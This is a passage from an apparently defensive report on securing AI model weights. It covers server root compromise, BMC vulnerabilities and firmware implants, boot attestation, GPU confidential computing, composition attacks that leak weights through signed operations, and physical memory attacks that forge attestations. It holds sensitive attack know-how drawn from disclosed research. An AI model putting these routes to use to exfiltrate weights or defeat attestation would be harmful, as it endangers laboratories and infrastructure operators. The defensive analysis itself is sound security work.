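Some logging systems also protect older entries on the host. They seal each batch with a secret key k<sub>i</sub>, compute the next key as k<sub>i+1</sub> = h(k<sub>i</sub>), where h is a one-way function, and erase the old key. An attacker who gains control of the host during batch i can forge that batch and later ones, but can't recover the earlier keys. An auditor who kept the first key on another machine can therefore detect changes to the older batches, although the attacker can still delete them.

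The GPU driver reports how busy each GPU is and which programs are using it. An attacker who replaces the driver can make a GPU look idle while it trains a model. A power meter in the rack can expose this, since a busy data-centre GPU can draw several hundred watts more than an idle one. The meter is much less useful if the GPU is meant to be busy and the attacker has only changed the job.

### Other jobs on the server

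The kernel and its GPU driver isolate jobs from one another, so an attacker with root can read the weights, prompts and credentials of every job on the host and change the jobs' results.

The compromised host remains isolated from other hosts, at least until the attacker finds a way to reach one. Jobs that finished before the break-in are exposed only through data they left behind, so wiping temporary storage after each job limits the damage.

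### What a BMC can do

Root access often opens a way into the BMC, the small computer used for remote administration. *Lights Out*, an August 2026 talk by Moore, the founder of the network-security company runZero, describes a BMC as having its own processor, memory, storage chip and user accounts. It starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any host software, and one login is enough to send keystrokes to the host or start the server from a disk image supplied over the network.

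Servers also have internal channels between the host and the BMC, meant for management tools. On many servers, the BMC gives every request on these channels administrator privileges without requiring a password, so someone with root on the host can create a BMC account or replace the BMC's firmware. Some widely used BMC chips also let host software read and write the BMC's memory directly. Researchers disclosed this weakness in January 2019, but according to Moore, manufacturers shipped affected parts for years afterwards.

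A BMC can also control its host. It can restart the host and interfere with its start-up, and some BMCs can read the host's memory while it runs. In 2019, researchers helping a victim of NotPetya, a destructive program that had encrypted the disk of a locked HPE server, used the server's BMC to recover the encryption keys. An attacker could read disk keys or weights from the host's main memory in the same way.

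Direct access to memory is harder on newer BMC chips. The IOMMU can confine a BMC to certain parts of main memory, just as it can a GPU. However, Moore reported in a companion talk that an attacker who controlled the BMC on some Supermicro boards could make the host restart with the IOMMU off.

Malware in a BMC can survive reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks because it sits on a separate chip. In 2021, researchers described iLOBleed, an implant in the BMCs of HPE servers that could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC's firmware, the implant faked the upgrade and stayed in place.

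This matters to AI developers that rent whole servers, since a previous customer may have had root on the same machine. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes CloudBorne, a 2019 demonstration in which the firmware-security company showed that a malicious BMC implant could remain in a rented cloud server after the server passed to the next customer.

### Flaws that let attackers into BMCs

An attacker may not need root on the host first. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's BMC software, MegaRAC. The software checked whether a request came from the server's own host partly by reading text that the sender could choose. An attacker who could reach the management interface could therefore pose as the host and get full control without a password. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

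AMI's BMC software is in millions of devices. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that Eclypsium confirmed a critical flaw in it on servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, and found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable systems on the public internet. AMI released patches, but each server manufacturer then had to pass them on to its customers.

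On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA (2025) cited evidence of active exploitation but did not describe the attacks, so the listing does not show whether any targets were AI companies.

AI servers use the same kind of software. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a study, first presented in 2023, of one AMI firmware package. Without the source code, the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in, and the firmware lacked standard defences that would have made this harder.

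The researchers then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change how the host started, and gained access to its operating system without a password. They also found that the BMC could write to the chip that stores the host's firmware settings, and used this to turn off Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up.

Moore's 2026 research covered far more products and produced 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity, across 31 vendors. Most required a valid login to exploit, but four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, did not. TechSpot lists Nvidia systems among those affected, because they derive from OpenBMC, an open-source project that several manufacturers build on.

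Moore also measured how many devices an attacker could take over without a credential:

| Devices scanned | Number | Vulnerable to previously known flaws | Vulnerable with the new findings included |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the public internet | 125,430 | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Inside company networks | 130,448 | 8.3% | 29.2% |

More than a fifth of the devices that answered on the internet appeared to be decoys set up to attract attackers, so the rate among real devices there is probably higher. The scans did not single out AI data centres, whose operators may well do better or worse.

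The research also suggests that such flaws are becoming easier to find. Moore used language models to analyse the firmware and measure its exposure. The models processed 38 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in about a month. Most of the leads were wrong, so checking them was a large part of the work.

### Secure boot and measured boot

The chain of start-up checks from a root of trust takes two forms. Secure boot blocks any stage that lacks an approved signature, while measured boot only records each stage's hash.

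The main version of secure boot on the host is part of UEFI, the standard firmware that starts most servers. UEFI Secure Boot checks the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, against a list of approved keys and hashes and a list of forbidden ones. The bootloader then normally checks the kernel. A root of trust lower in the machine has to check the UEFI firmware itself.

Measured boot usually stores its record in a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip with registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only extend a register, which replaces its old value R with

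R<sub>new</sub> = H(R ‖ m),

where m is the hash of the next piece of software, ‖ means joining the two values, and H is a hash function. Malicious software that has already been recorded can't find another m that brings the register back to an approved value. The registers reset only when the machine restarts.

For attestation, the TPM signs the register values together with a random number from the verifier, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The host also sends an ordinary list of the individual hashes, and the verifier recalculates the register values from this list to check that they match the signed ones.

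One register records the firmware, another its configuration and another the state of Secure Boot, according to a diagram by the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2019). A verifier could therefore have noticed when Nvidia's researchers turned Secure Boot off, because the value in the register for Secure Boot would have changed.

When someone restores a compromised server, secure boot keeps an altered bootloader or kernel from starting again, but it does not prove to other machines that it was on. Measured boot provides that proof but does not block anything itself, so another machine has to act on it, for instance by withholding the disk key and the weights until the measurements match the expected values.

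Neither method detects an attacker who breaks in after start-up and changes only what is in memory. Host measurements don't normally include the BMC's firmware, which needs its own checks. If an attacker replaces the first code that takes measurements, the replacement can record the approved hashes instead of the true ones. That original code therefore has to be unchangeable or checked by hardware.

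### When the signature check is flawed

Secure boot and signed updates both depend on the program that checks the signatures. In January 2025, the server maker Supermicro fixed a flaw in its BMC update check. Researchers at the security company Binarly then found a way around the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other boards (CVE-2025-6198). *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains both.

A Supermicro firmware file includes a table that lists the regions the signature covers. Before installing a file, the BMC hashed those regions and compared the result with the signature. But it took the table from the new file without verifying it first. Binarly's researchers wrote a table that pointed to an untouched copy of the signed content in an unused part of the file. The signature matched the copy, and the BMC installed the altered code along with it.

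The board with CVE-2025-6198 also had a root of trust, which should have detected altered firmware at the next start. But it checked only the BMC's bootloader, so the BMC ran the researchers' altered kernel. A hash of the complete file would have exposed the change, because moving the genuine content altered the file.

The Hacker News (2025) gives the two flaws medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4, while heise's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* rates both as high. The scores are lower because an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to exploit either flaw. On a server where root on the host automatically gives that access, the higher rating seems more realistic.

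Binarly also got past the next fixes. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concludes that the January 2026 patches closed the hole, after more than a year and three rounds of updates. He cautions, however, that Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and that on one board the new checks ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with root on the BMC might bypass them.

In June 2026, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* announced another flaw that could lead to permanent compromise of the BMC. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, had found the flaw through its red team, which tests the company's own systems by attacking them. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of the flaw.

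A correct signature check can also accept a signed program that has a dangerous flaw. In 2020, Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in the bootloader that most Linux systems use. Attackers with root could install an old, validly signed copy to bypass Secure Boot. Manufacturers can add such copies to the list of forbidden software, but Eclypsium warns that servers typically do not update this list automatically. Measured boot helps because the old copy has a different hash, so a verifier can require the current version.

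Operators also have to keep the approved keys up to date. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) urges them to check their settings as the industry replaces expiring signing certificates from 2011 with ones from 2023.

### Restoring a compromised server

After an attacker has had root, the operator has to decide how far down to clean. The server should first come off both its ordinary network and its management network, because an implant in the BMC could otherwise interfere with the repair. Each further step removes more:

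| Action | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the operating system | Malware in the files it overwrites | Implants in the firmware of the host, BMC, drives, network cards or GPUs |
| Replace the drives | Everything on the old drives, including their firmware | Implants in all the other firmware |
| Update the BMC through its own interface | An implant that the update really overwrites | An implant that fakes the update, as iLOBleed did |
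| Rewrite the BMC and UEFI chips with separate equipment | Implants stored on those chips | Implants in other devices |
| Replace the motherboard | The old board's chips and their firmware | Implants in any cards or drives moved to the new board |

Rewriting chips by hand is slow, and a data centre may have thousands of servers. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018) recommend that manufacturers build in mechanisms to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that get through, and recover from them. In one common design, a separate chip checks the BMC's and the host's firmware before either starts, and replaces a bad copy with a clean one from protected storage. If that chip had a flaw like Supermicro's, it would accept the altered firmware and leave it in place.

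The operator also has to replace every credential that was on the server, working from a clean machine. An attacker who kept an administrator's key could otherwise regain access. Before the server rejoins the cluster, a remote verifier should check its measurements. None of this undoes the theft of weights the attacker has already copied, and checkpoints saved during the break-in remain suspect.

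### From one host to the cluster

Large AI jobs run on many servers at once, so these servers often share keys, software and administrators. Many training clusters use a scheduler called Slurm to assign jobs to servers, and it commonly authenticates messages with a secret key shared by every server. An attacker with root on one server can read the key and send requests as any user, including Slurm's administrator, to start jobs across the whole cluster.

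Kubernetes gives each server a more limited identity, but root on a server still exposes the credentials of all the containers running there. If any of those credentials belongs to a management tool with power over the entire cluster, the attacker gets that power too. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping such tools on servers that never run users' jobs.

An attacker can also spread from a compromised host through shared storage. If every server loads its Python packages from one folder and the compromised host can write to it, the attacker can add malicious code to every job. Making the folder read-only for GPU servers prevents this if the storage server enforces the restriction. If an administrator logs in to the compromised host with a reusable password, the attacker can record it and try it elsewhere.

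The management network can connect machines that the ordinary network keeps apart. An attacker with root on a host may take over its BMC, use that to reach other BMCs on the same network, and then control their hosts. runZero warns that the flaws it found may let attackers get around network segmentation, which divides a network to contain break-ins. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, describes a hypothetical one in which a compromised BMC sends thousands of servers into endless restarts that operators can stop only by going to the machines. Researchers have demonstrated takeover from host to BMC and from BMC to host, so an operator can't rule out such an attack where BMCs share a network and have the same flaw or password.

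The software that sets up servers also has access to their BMCs. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a tool that installs operating systems on whole servers. The flaw let a user with permission to set up a server send arbitrary commands to its BMC, which only system administrators should have been able to do.

Moore advises turning off IPMI, the old management protocol behind many of the flaws, and then the host's internal channel to the BMC. He also recommends a different username and password for every BMC, and a separate virtual network for each where possible. A BMC should have its own network port, because a BMC that shares the host's port may be reachable from networks the operator never meant it to join. Moore says cloud companies that rent out whole servers already turn off the internal channel, because their customers have root from the start.

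## GPU confidential computing: keeping data from the host's administrator

On an ordinary server, an attacker with root on the host can read the memory of every job. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The processor encrypts a job's memory with a key that no software on the host can obtain, and the job's owner can demand proof that the protection is on before releasing the model's weights.

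For years this protection covered only the main processor. That limited its use for AI, because a model has to leave the protected memory to reach the GPU. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs, first in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and then in Blackwell. Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a third version for Rubin GPUs.

### Which attackers the design is meant to stop

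*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the threat model for the H100. The attacker may be an outsider who has broken into a cloud's management system, or one of the cloud's administrators. Either may control the host's start-up firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and read its main memory. They may also use the BMC to change the GPU's settings, install different GPU firmware, reassign the GPU to another virtual machine, or intercept traffic on PCIe, the link between the main processor and the GPU.

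The threat model excludes denial of service, since whoever runs the host can switch it off, and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe the wires between the chip and its memory. Nvidia's designers considered such probing impractical, so the H100 relies on access controls and doesn't encrypt its memory. A laboratory worried about attacks by states may be less comfortable with that exclusion, particularly as researchers have already defeated the main processor's protection with a device on the memory bus.

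### How the virtual machine and the GPU set up the protection

The hypervisor starts the job in a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP processor feature. The processor encrypts each such machine's private memory with a temporary key unique to that machine. The hypervisor still controls when the machine runs, but gets only encrypted data if it reads that memory.

The processor also records a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents and can include it in a signed statement called a quote. A remote party can use the quote to check that a genuine processor, with a particular version of its security firmware, started a virtual machine with those contents, but the quote does not cover the GPU.

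The GPU's own start-up checks begin with the FSP, one of its security processors. The FSP's permanent start-up code checks the FSP's firmware, and so does the external security chip if there is one. The Nvidia driver, which here runs inside the virtual machine, then sends over the GSP's firmware, and the FSP launches it only if it carries Nvidia's signature.

An attacker with root on the host therefore can't install their own GPU firmware. They could still install an old signed version with a known flaw, or leave confidential mode off. A remote party can't rule out either from the signature checks alone, so it needs the GPU's attestation report.

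A host can normally read a GPU's control registers and memory. In confidential mode, the GPU also has a firewall that hides most of the registers and blocks the host's access to a protected region, which can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Once the GPU's computing units have accessed the protected region, they can't access memory outside it, so a GPU kernel can't simply write the weights somewhere the host can read them.

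The driver and the GSP next agree on a master secret using the standard SPDM protocol. The host can watch the exchange but can't work out the secret. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from the secret: six for the GSP, six for the security processor SEC2, and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data. Each direction has different keys, and programs have different keys from the kernel driver. The remote party takes no part in the exchange, so it relies on the driver to carry it out correctly.

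The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so data such as the weights reaches it in three steps:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data with a session key and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary main memory that the GPU can also reach.
2. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and writes it to the protected region.

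Results return the same way in reverse. Both sides advance a counter with every message, so the check fails if the host resends an old one. The host can still see when data moves and how much, and it can block the transfer. The remote party receives no new evidence at this stage, so it has to use what it knows about the software at each end to infer that the transfers are safe.

### The attestation report and its chain of keys

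Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and only a security processor on the chip can use it. This key certifies a separate attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports. Nvidia's certificates authenticate the identity key. A verifier can follow the chain from a report's signature back to Nvidia's root certificate, and use an online Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

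Public sources disagree about whether SEC2 or the FSP produces the report. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes no difference to users, because the design requires trust in both.

The report contains 64 measurement records of the GPU's firmware and security settings. The verifier compares them with reference values that Nvidia signs and publishes for each approved version. As with a TPM, the report includes a random number from the verifier to show that it is new. The remote party learns that Nvidia made this GPU, which firmware it has loaded, and whether confidential mode is on, so it can detect an old firmware version or a disabled protection.

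Like measured boot, the report blocks nothing by itself, so another machine has to act on it. In Nvidia's recommended arrangement, the model stays encrypted until a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, has checked the evidence and sent the key into the virtual machine's protected memory. A host that fails the check can still refuse to run the job, but it doesn't get the decrypted weights.

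### Which layers the measurements cover

The GPU's report covers only the GPU, so evidence about the programs that use it has to come from the confidential virtual machine. On Intel processors, one register holds the hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, usually its start-up firmware. Software inside the machine can extend four more registers, much as a host extends the registers of a TPM. The firmware normally uses these four registers to record the operating-system kernel and its settings.

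The ML framework is on the virtual machine's disk, so these early measurements may not include it. A developer can have the framework measured too by building a read-only disk image and putting the image's hash in the kernel's measured settings. The kernel then rejects any disk block that doesn't match. Without a step like this, two virtual machines with different copies of PyTorch could produce identical quotes.

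| Layer | Evidence available to a remote party |
|---|---|
| GPU firmware and security settings | The GPU's report |
| The main processor's security firmware | The processor's quote |
| The virtual machine's start-up firmware | The quote |
| The kernel and the Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine | The quote, if earlier software records them before they run |
| The ML framework and other packages | The quote, but only if the developer adds them to the measured software |
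| Packages downloaded and GPU kernels generated later | None by default |
| Weights and training data | None, unless measured software records their hashes |
| The host's operating system, hypervisor and BMC | None, because the design treats them as hostile |

Like measured boot on an ordinary host, these measurements miss anything an attacker changes in memory after the software has loaded.

### A compromised framework under full protection

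Confidential computing protects the whole virtual machine from the host, so a malicious framework running inside it gets the same protection as a legitimate one.

Suppose a laboratory built a disk image on 30 April 2026 with the infected version of PyTorch Lightning and added the image's hash to its approved list. A cloud company starts the image on a server with an H100. The processor's quote matches the list and the GPU's report is genuine and up to date, so the key broker releases the key. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, and the malicious code reads them from the memory of its own process. All the protections work as designed, because attestation only checks which software is running and can't show whether it is harmless.

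An attacker who also has root on the host has another way to get the weights out. The host usually simulates the virtual machine's network card and disk, so the malicious code could write the weights unencrypted to either device, and the attacker could collect them on the host. Limits on outgoing data at the edge of the data centre would still apply, but a firewall running on the host would not help.

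The session keys may also be at risk. Gu and colleagues observed that CUDA's closed library fetches some of them into the process that uses the GPU, which is also where the framework runs. All channels on one copy engine share these keys, so malicious code in that process might be able to pass the host a key that also decrypts another program's transfers in the same virtual machine. The researchers did not test this.

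Attestation still stops someone who controls only the host from swapping the approved framework for a malicious one, provided the measurements cover the framework. The attacker has to get the malicious code into the image before the laboratory approves it. Reviewing the image's source and rebuilding it independently become more valuable, because the laboratory can check that its servers started the version it reviewed. If it discovers a bad version, it can remove that version's hash from the list, and the broker will refuse keys to any machine that later starts with it.

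### What researchers found on the H100

Nvidia publishes few details of how its protection works, and most of the code is closed. Gu and colleagues studied it by modifying the open part of the driver to record what passed between a confidential virtual machine and an H100.

The first test checked the firewall. A program acting as a hostile host read all 16 megabytes of the address range for the control registers, four bytes at a time, on one H100 in normal mode and one in confidential mode. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations still returned other values. Some of these are presumably necessary for managing the GPU, but Nvidia has not documented them, so outsiders can't tell whether any reveals something useful.

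The researchers then examined six routes by which data or commands cross the part of the machine that the host controls:

| Route | What the protection covered | What the host could still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The contents of commands and replies | Message headers and positions in the queue |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | How long each transfer took |
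| Reports of GPU memory errors | The contents of the reports | A pointer that moved whenever an error occurred |
| Management of memory shared between processor and GPU | Most commands and queues | The queue of the channel that sets up the others |
| Erasing GPU memory | The erase commands, against alteration | The text of the commands, and the signal that erasing had finished |
| CUDA programs | Probably the data, code and settings | Unknown, because the library is closed |

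The command queue was the most exposed. A table in ordinary memory listed the address of every part of the queue, starting with the table's own address, so an attacker could find the table by searching for a page of memory that contained its own address. The headers then gave strong clues about the type of command the driver was sending. A host couldn't read or forge commands, but it might be able to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder them by changing the queue positions.

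Timing leaked less information. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. A host that timed the commands could therefore estimate the size of a transfer, though the researchers didn't use this to recover any secret.

The experiments found leaks about the pattern of activity and some room to interfere with the order of operations, but they exposed no weights, prompts or keys. The CUDA row matters most to AI developers because CUDA carries the weights and the GPU kernels. It is also the least certain row, because the researchers could see which keys the library requested but had to infer how it used them.

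Gu and colleagues recommended that Nvidia encrypt the queue information and either make transfer timing uniform or add random delays. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team, but their paper doesn't describe a reply. Newer drivers use separate keys for erase commands, whereas older ones reused a key from another channel. Gu and colleagues don't say whether their report prompted the change.

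### Several GPUs and whole servers

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast GPU-to-GPU link. On Hopper GPUs, confidential mode leaves this link unencrypted to save time, so cloud companies must assign a whole group of linked GPUs to one customer. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among the improvements in the B100, the first Blackwell data-centre GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that only access controls protect the memory. They found almost no slowdown in calculations that stayed on the GPU, which fits their description but doesn't rule out fast encryption. Until Nvidia clarifies this, a laboratory that expects attackers to open the GPU's package shouldn't count on encrypted memory.

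Yin and Wang also tested a server with eight B300 GPUs, which the cloud company can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran two confidential virtual machines at once, each with two GPUs, and each could see only its own pair. But the host runs Fabric Manager, the program that sets up the routes between GPUs, and a customer can't verify the program, its settings or the routes. Encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, so this gap may matter more for availability than for secrecy. Yin and Wang did not test what a malicious Fabric Manager could do.

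In October 2026 Nvidia added a version of confidential computing for customers who rent whole servers. According to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, it lets developers of frontier models run sensitive jobs on dedicated servers owned by other companies. Nvidia says the customer operates and verifies the environment, which keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary.

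This arrangement, called Confidential Bare Metal, addresses a different threat from the confidential virtual machine: it is for a laboratory that distrusts the company that owns the building. If the laboratory runs the host's operating system itself, that system may well be inside the boundary, in which case an attacker who gained root on it would be inside too. On its product page, Nvidia promises protection from the provider but not from such an attacker. A laboratory that wants protection from its own administrators should check whether the host's operating system is inside the boundary before giving up the virtual machine.

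### What the protection costs

Operators will probably leave a security feature off if it slows their service too much. In an early H100 test, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that a server that kept switching between three language models handled 45% to 70% more requests with confidential mode off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested one model at a time and found that, with confidential mode on, requests took about 21% longer for a small model and 27% to 30% longer for a larger one.

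Nvidia, by contrast, advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Measurements on Blackwell GPUs in 2026 show how both kinds of result can be true.

Under confidential computing, calculations on the GPU run at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal rate. The slowdown comes from moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU, where the transfer rate fell from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Each transfer also takes a fixed setup time, whatever its size. AI software tends to make many small transfers in parallel, which normally works well but works badly when the transfers have to queue for encryption.

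With standard settings, several language models lost 13% to 27% of their throughput. For one model, turning off a vLLM option that tries to overlap transfers with other work recovered 57% of the loss. Loading a model with 120 billion weights took 287 seconds with the usual loader and 8.4 seconds with one designed for confidential mode. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

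*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on B200s, each run with and without confidential mode on the same server. Sending the GPU one kernel took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. In a test program that sent about 181 kernels per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. The ratio fell to 1.04 when the program recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one package, called a CUDA graph.

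Language-model services lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput when well configured, and 30% to 40% when their settings were unsuitable. Training on eight GPUs had an overhead of 10% to 13% because the GPUs constantly exchanged encrypted data, and no setting removed that overhead. Both Blackwell teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, which have an interest in low figures. But the teams also published high figures, and both traced the overhead to the same source.

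The mode can also weaken security by making it harder for developers to notice unexplained work on the GPU, such as the extra training steps of a hidden backdoor. Asad and Grunseid found that, to guard against leaks, it disables detailed profiling of GPU kernels and makes some GPU timers unreliable.

Future hardware should reduce the transfer overhead by letting the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. Gu and colleagues report that Linux first added support for this in February 2026, but that Nvidia's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell at the time.

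### What the SL5 draft requires of AI chips

Nvidia's design depends on the main processor as well as the GPU. The driver in the confidential virtual machine holds the session keys and sends the GPU its commands. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection can take the driver's place, and the GPU cannot detect the substitution.

Thiergart and colleagues identify this dependence as a gap in Blackwell. Their SL5 draft requires the AI chip, not the host, to control which parts of the chip's memory the host can reach, and even an administrator must not be able to override this control. Data should arrive encrypted from its origin. The chip must cut off the host's access before decrypting the data, and encrypt any results before restoring access.

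The draft also requires the chip to check a signature on all the code it runs, including firmware and every compiled operation in a model. A compromised framework could no longer run a kernel it had written itself, but the laboratory would have to generate and sign all its legitimate kernels in advance.

Signatures alone are not enough, because a hostile host can combine signed operations in harmful ways. Suppose a laboratory has signed one operation that copies an array and another that returns a finished answer to the user. Both are harmless in normal use, but a host that chooses their order and inputs could copy a block of weights into the space for the answer and then run the second operation to return it. Repeating this would move the weights off the chip a block at a time, and every operation would have a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say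 that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

They suggest two defences. The chip's firmware could verify that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, the laboratory could merge many operations into a few large GPU kernels and check that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. Merging doesn't need the chip maker's cooperation, but it could make the laboratory's software much more complicated.

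Other requirements address attacks that the commercial threat model leaves out. Chips must encrypt the links between them, keep their keys in a part that the host can't access, and resist tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, including in the computing cores. A chip that detects tampering might erase its secrets.

The draft urges laboratories to approach chip makers while new chips are still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable chips will arrive in time, and whether checks on the order of operations are feasible for training, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings.

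### Ascend-CC

Thiergart and colleagues point to a research design that already has some of these features. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at ETH Zurich and Huawei's Zurich research centre, describes a system for Huawei's NPUs (neural processing units), which do the same job as GPUs in AI servers. The system treats the NPU as the only trusted part of the server. The host's processor, operating system, driver and copy of PyTorch are all untrusted.

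The owner of the model encrypts the weights, the input data and the compiled operations for a particular NPU. The host's software still reserves memory and schedules the work, but it handles only encrypted material. Before the NPU decrypts anything, it removes the host's access to the memory involved. It also checks the sequence of tasks, a process called task attestation, so the host can't mount a composition attack by rearranging permitted operations. On a prototype with Huawei's Ascend 910A, the protection increased running time by 0.028% to 0.91%.

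| Question | Nvidia's confidential virtual machine | Ascend-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Does secrecy depend on the main processor? | Yes | No |
| Can PyTorch on the server read the weights? | Yes, because it runs inside the protection | No, because it receives them encrypted |
| Who decides which operations run? | The software in the virtual machine | The owner in advance, with checks by the NPU |
| Can customers buy it? | Yes | No, it is a research prototype |

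Ascend-CC is therefore a better match for a threat model in which the framework on the server is compromised. But it doesn't entirely remove the framework from the trusted computing base, because someone has to turn the model into a list of operations before encrypting it, usually with an ML framework and a compiler. If malicious code on the machine that does this conversion adds a backdoor to the operations, the altered list will pass the NPU's checks and run. The owner can at least do the conversion once, on a small isolated machine, which is easier to defend than every server that runs the model.

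The approach is harder to apply to training, because researchers would need to prepare and approve a new list each time they changed the code. They would also rely on the framework to define the training calculation, and a chip cannot check from a valid list of operations whether that calculation is the one they intended.

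## Physical access to the server and forged attestations

Confidential computing protects against an attacker with root on the host because software can do only what the processor allows. On an Intel server with TDX, host software that tries to read a protected virtual machine's memory gets a fixed pattern instead.

Someone who can open the server can intercept protected data outside the processor. The data travels across the motherboard in encrypted form to separate memory modules, and a device placed on that route can record it. The attacker may need only a few minutes with the machine. They can also buy a server, extract its keys and use them to forge attestations that deceive remote users.

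### Three attacks on server memory

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they disclosed in October 2025. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, an area of a machine that hardware protects from the rest. The researchers placed a recording device between the processor and its DDR5 memory, the type in recent servers. Their equipment cost less than 1,000 dollars, while earlier work had estimated about 170,000. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system, which the server's owner can do.

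On Intel servers with Intel's best attestation rating, "UpToDate", the team recovered the key that certifies a machine's other attestation keys. With that key, the researchers could sign a quote for any virtual machine they described, using any computer and with no protection running. One forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

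The result for AMD was narrower. On Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. This broke the virtual machine's secrecy, but the key belonged to the program, not to AMD's attestation system.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared about a month earlier. Both worked on the older DDR4 memory, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes them as specific to third-generation Xeon servers. They broke SGX, an Intel feature that protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine.

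| Attack | Memory | What the device did | Most serious result on Intel servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Recorded traffic | Forged SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Made several addresses lead to the same place in memory | Reading and changing SGX-protected data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Recorded traffic | Forged SGX and TDX quotes |

According to the Ritual essay, the WireTap attack takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail takes about 15. TEE.fail matters more for AI because it works against TDX, which can protect the virtual machine that controls an Nvidia GPU.

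### Why encryption did not hide the keys

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically. Write

c = E<sub>k</sub>(a, p)

for the encrypted form of a value p, stored at address a under key k. The calculation includes no random number or counter, so the same value at the same address always gives the same c until the key changes.

Suppose a program stores either 0 or 1 at one address. An observer sees a different ciphertext for each value, so they can tell whenever the value changes. If they know that the program starts with 0, they can read every later value without learning k. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) acknowledges that a physical attacker can build a dictionary this way for each 16-byte block.

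Sixteen bytes can hold 2<sup>128</sup> different values, so a dictionary is useful only where a program uses a few predictable ones. It is therefore probably a poor way to read a model's weights directly. Cryptographic keys are a better target. The signing software the researchers attacked processed a secret number a few bits at a time, using each group to choose an entry from a table. By recognising the encrypted entries, the researchers identified the ones the software had chosen and worked out the secret number. On Intel, they needed to observe only one signature.

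The program on the AMD server used code designed to take the same time whatever the secret was. This standard precaution keeps running time from revealing the secret, but it doesn't hide repeated values.

Intel had used stronger encryption before. The original SGX, on PC processors, varied the encryption each time it wrote a value. Chuang and colleagues explain that server processors dropped this to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel's paper sets out what remains, with or without an optional mode that checks whether stored data has changed:

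| Protection | Against software on the host | Against physical attack, ordinary mode | Against physical attack, integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detects altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Prevents the replay of old data | Yes | No | No |

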